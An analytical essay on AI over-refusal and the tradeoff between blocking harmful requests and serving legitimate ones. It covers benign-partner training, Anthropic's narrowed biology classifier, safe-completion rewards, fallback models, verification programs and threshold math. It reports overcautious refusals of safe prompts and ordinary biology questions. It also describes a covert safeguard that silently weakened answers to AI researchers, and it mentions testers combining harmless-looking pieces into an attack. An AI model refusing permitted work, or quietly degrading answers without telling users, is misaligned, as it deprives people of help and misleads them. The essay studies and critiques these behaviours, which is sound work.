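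Training on refusals alone made the model refuse far too much. After training on about 40,000 harmful political prompts, it refused 85 percent of the harmful political prompts in a test, up from 9 percent. The share of its responses that were unsafe on three general benchmarks fell from 26 percent to 0.14 percent. But it also refused 74 percent of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2 percent.

The researchers then built pairs of prompts on the same topic that differ only in intent. For example, a request for messages that scare older voters away from the polls might be paired with a question about why turnout varies with age. They added about 5,000 benign prompts from these pairs to the training data. Training pushed the model toward refusing harmful prompts and penalized any change from the original model's response probabilities on benign ones, which discourages the model from refusing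 similar but harmless requests.

These are the results for 1,539 held-out pairs, with the separation that the formula from the section on overlapping requests implies:

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Implied separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without benign partners | 91.88% | 32.94% | 1.8 |
| With benign partners | 87.72% | 4.16% | 2.9 |

The model wrongly refused 443 fewer benign prompts and missed 64 more harmful ones. If the threshold alone had moved, lowering over-refusal to 4.16 percent would have reduced refusals of harmful prompts to about 54 percent. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better separating harmful prompts from benign ones.

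Still, the share of harmful prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 8 to 12 percent, so a developer with a fixed harm limit would have to give up some of the improvement. With a limit of 1 percent, a separation of 2.9 would mean refusing about 28 percent of benign prompts, which is still high but much lower than the 69 percent at the original separation.

The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the same kind of generator produced the training pairs and the test pairs, and the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates. The model may have partly learned how this generator phrases benign requests. The evidence covers only one topic and mostly one model.

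Other benign examples helped too, and the source of their answers mattered. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers from an outside dataset with the model's own checked answers, refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent, with a modest increase in unsafe responses elsewhere. Adding almost 12,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous also reduced over-refusal. Their effect on harmful answers is unclear, because the paper's main text reports a decrease but a figure caption reports an increase.

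### Narrowing the biology classifier

Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology requests before Anthropic revised it in August 2026. The revision cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Anthropic's staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", a set of rules about what to block, and described harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier.

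Fable 5 can now help people more often with understanding symptoms, interpreting lab results or studying biology, and it gives clinicians more support. But virology, toxicology and molecular design remain restricted, and Anthropic says the model is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 percent reduction probably comes mostly from everyday questions, and virologists may have noticed little change.

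Anthropic doesn't give a rate of missed harmful requests in its announcement. It says only that it verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. Without a miss rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separation and how much from a looser threshold.

Suppose the separation was 3 and the original classifier blocked 98 percent of benign biology requests. An 85 percent reduction would cut that to about 15 percent. If Anthropic had only moved the threshold, the share of harmful requests that got through would have risen from almost zero to about 2.6 percent. If the separation had also increased to 4, the share would have been about 0.16 percent.

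Anthropic describes both kinds of change. The classifier became better at distinguishing benign from dual-use requests, and it now blocks fewer very likely benign requests as a precaution. The company calls this band of requests the safety margin.

More testing can also make a smaller margin safe. In the earlier example, a developer with 600 harmful test prompts had to accept an over-refusal rate of 47 percent to be 95 percent sure that harmful compliance was below 1 percent. With 6,000 test prompts, the model could fulfill about 46 of them at the same level of confidence, and over-refusal would fall to about 28 percent. The classifier and the limit would stay the same, but the developer would no longer need most of the margin that covered uncertainty. This only works if the test prompts resemble what attackers send.

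### Partial answers instead of refusals

A flat refusal is safe but barely helps the user. A safe response that helps more is like a baseline action with a higher reward, r0, and a higher r0 lowers the regret bounds for safe bandits.

Those bounds are only an analogy for a deployed model, but a simpler formula applies directly:

loss = share of legitimate requests blocked × (value of a full answer − value of what the user gets instead)

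*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to reduce the second factor in GPT-5. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to judge the user's intent and then either comply or refuse. One of these models, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

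Safe-completion training scores the response instead. It rates each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A serious violation gets a safety score of 0, and a minor one gets a score between 0 and 1. A response can be rated helpful for doing the task, or for explaining why it can't and offering a useful alternative. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 withheld the technical specifications but pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

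This reward has no explicit harm limit. A response with helpfulness 1 and safety 0.6 scores 0.6, which is higher than the 0.5 for a completely safe response with helpfulness 0.5. But if the model finds a completely safe response with helpfulness 0.7, that response scores highest. A good safe alternative therefore also makes training less likely to favor a minor violation.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using an automated grader to score responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. Among safe responses, its helpfulness was more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly higher for benign and dual-use prompts. Much of the measured helpfulness gain therefore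 comes from more useful refusals of malicious requests, and is little evidence about over-refusal.

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. These prompts include both dangerous and harmless requests, so the result doesn't directly measure over-refusal either.

The researchers also had people compare responses to 2,000 prompts, mostly without knowing OpenAI's safety rules:

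| Comparison | Training | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | Safe-completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5's mistakes were also milder. Of its unsafe responses to the biology prompts, 14.7 percent had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's.

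Partial answers still fail a professional who needs the missing details. Someone could also combine several of them into something harmful, and a model that judges one response at a time could miss this. The outside testers of Fable 5.1 got a working attack by combining pieces that each looked harmless.

### Handing requests to a weaker model

A fallback model also raises r0. With a separation of 3 and a harm limit of 1 percent, the filter blocks 25 percent of legitimate requests. If the system refuses those requests, users lose 25 percent of the value of their requests. If a fallback model answers them instead, and its answers are worth 80 percent as much as the main model's, users lose 5 percent.

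But the fallback also receives nearly all the harmful requests. Suppose its answers do 0.5 percent as much harm as the main model's, and the limit counts this harm too. The fallback then uses up half of the 1 percent limit, so the filter has to divert about 34 percent of legitimate requests. The loss is about 7 percent, still far below 25 percent. If the fallback does more than 1 percent as much harm as the main model, no threshold can meet the limit.

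A more capable fallback is usually more useful to both legitimate and malicious users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page compares that model with Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 percent in protein design, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 percent. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the scores were 76.3 and 67.6 percent. Benchmark scores don't directly measure usefulness or harm, but these suggest that a protein designer, legitimate or malicious, would lose little by using unrestricted Opus instead of Mythos. Anthropic's Opus models therefore have safeguards too, and a request can get blocked twice.

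On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 75.3 percent. Most of the tasks never trigger a safeguard, so the average difference of 0.7 points is a poor measure of how much a biologist loses on the tasks that do.

The fallback's value also depends on how it works. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged biology requests to Fable 5 and 5.1 currently go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, memory and search results, so a document can cause a switch even if the user's message is harmless.

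Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a blocked request gets no answer. To discourage coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before the model writes anything, so a researcher can pay for a request that was blocked by mistake.

### The dispute over hidden limits

Users can compensate for a weaker answer only if they know it is weaker. Fable 5's original safeguard on advanced AI development weakened answers without notifying users. It covered requests such as help building infrastructure to train large AI models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the backlash to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card.

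Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. The policy could damage trust much more widely, because any AI researcher who got a poor answer had reason to wonder whether the policy was the cause. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

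Anthropic apologized the day after the launch and made the hidden safeguard visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. In its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower, which had allowed the company to launch quickly with very few false positives.

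Attackers have a harder time learning to avoid a filter if they don't know when it has caught them, which helps preserve the separation. But hiding the limit also lowers r0, possibly below zero, because a user who unknowingly gets a bad answer may build on it instead of switching to another tool, as they could after a refusal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

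Making the limit visible did not settle whether Anthropic should have it at all. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, who proposed reversing the policy so that the company with the best model stops using it for advanced AI work while everyone else has access. Howard also warned that Anthropic's approach would increase the imbalance of power. A better fallback would not answer his objection, which is about who should be limited. Anthropic still restricts a narrow set of AI development tasks, including distributed training and AI chip design, but now does so openly.

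### Checking who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes using verified information about the user to decide borderline requests when their text doesn't reveal their purpose.

In the threshold model, information about the user acts as a second risk score. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed, with separations μ₁ and μ₂, the best combination of them has a separation of

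√(μ₁² + μ₂²)

If the text alone gives a separation of 3, information about the user must give a separation of about 2.6 on its own to raise the total to 4. If the text gives no separation, the total is whatever the user information gives.

Several programs now offer this kind of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which it expanded in October 2026, has three levels for security professionals. Anthropic also has a program for life scientists, and OpenAI offers a less restricted version of its services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

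| Program | Who can apply |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations, and individuals with a paid plan |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only, with a review that involves the US government |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science researchers, subject to vetting |
| OpenAI, life science access | Selected institutions with service agreements |

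Everyone can still use Anthropic's general models for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws. Anthropic recommends verification for work that its filters may block, such as testing whether an exploit works or attacking a client's network with permission. Approval doesn't remove every limit. Under the program's earlier rules, applicants could not unlock activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware.

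Applicants give up some privacy. They have to identify themselves and describe their work. The cybersecurity program also normally requires them to let Anthropic keep data for safety monitoring, with human review of automated warnings. For Mythos models, the default retention period is 30 days. Anthropic plans to let customers store this data in their own systems, and until then some organizations that are already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption.

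Verification also takes time. Anthropic aims to respond to cybersecurity applications within seven business days, and access to Mythos through other companies' cloud services takes about five more. Biologists had to wait much longer for a program. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos. Vetted life scientists can now use Mythos 5.2.

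Some legitimate users will not qualify. Anthropic may turn down organizations whose identity it can't confirm, whose main business isn't defensive work, or who operate under laws that could be used to force them to share access. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Approved companies need separate permission to use the models on a customer's systems, and Anthropic isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers would use directly. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but its program is open only to selected institutions.

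Verification can increase refusals for unverified users. Suppose the text gives a separation of 3, the limit on harmful compliance is 1 percent, and 60 percent of legitimate requests come from verified users, who get full access. If 0.5 percent of harmful requests also come from verified accounts, through theft or dishonest employees, they use up half the limit. The filter for everyone else then has to be stricter, and it refuses about 34 percent of their legitimate requests, up from 25 percent without verification. Overall over-refusal still falls to about 13 percent, but only verified users benefit.

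Account security is especially important in these programs for the same reason. Anthropic requires users with Defense Access to adopt a phishing-resistant login method by December 15, 2026, and to stop using ordinary access keys, which an attacker could steal. These measures protect the separation that verification provides, but they add work for small teams and independent researchers.

### Better separation or a looser limit

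Developers can also answer more legitimate requests by accepting more harm. In the normal-score model, the over-refusal rate is

Φ(z − μ)

where z depends only on the harm limit. It is 2.33 for a limit of 1 percent and 2.05 for a limit of 2 percent. Loosening the limit from 1 to 2 percent therefore has the same effect on over-refusal as adding 0.27 standard deviations of separation, whatever the separation was to begin with.

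This table compares it with adding a full standard deviation. The last column uses the original separation and the 1 percent limit, but blocked requests go to a harmless fallback whose answers are worth 80 percent as much. Each figure is the share of legitimate requests' value that users lose, counting a refusal as a complete loss.

| Separation (μ) | 1% limit | One more standard deviation | 2% limit | Fallback |
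|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 63% | 85% | 18% |
| 2 | 63% | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.7% | 17% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

At a separation of 3, one more standard deviation saves about 20 percentage points, and the looser limit saves about 8. To save 20 points by loosening the limit alone, the developer would have to raise it to about 9 percent, which would let through nine times as many harmful requests. López-Ávila and colleagues tested benign training partners on political prompts and found that they increased the implied separation by about one standard deviation, but this gain may not carry over to biology or cybersecurity.

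The looser limit can still be worthwhile if the harm is minor. When 99 in 100 requests are legitimate and the separation is 3, raising the limit from 1 to 2 percent lets the model answer nearly 800 more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for mild insults, but not if they are for help with a biological weapon.

The fallback saves about as much as the extra standard deviation when the separation is 3, and considerably more when it is 1 or 2. So when harmful and legitimate requests overlap heavily, a developer may gain more by improving what blocked users receive than by improving the filter, as long as the fallback does almost no harm.
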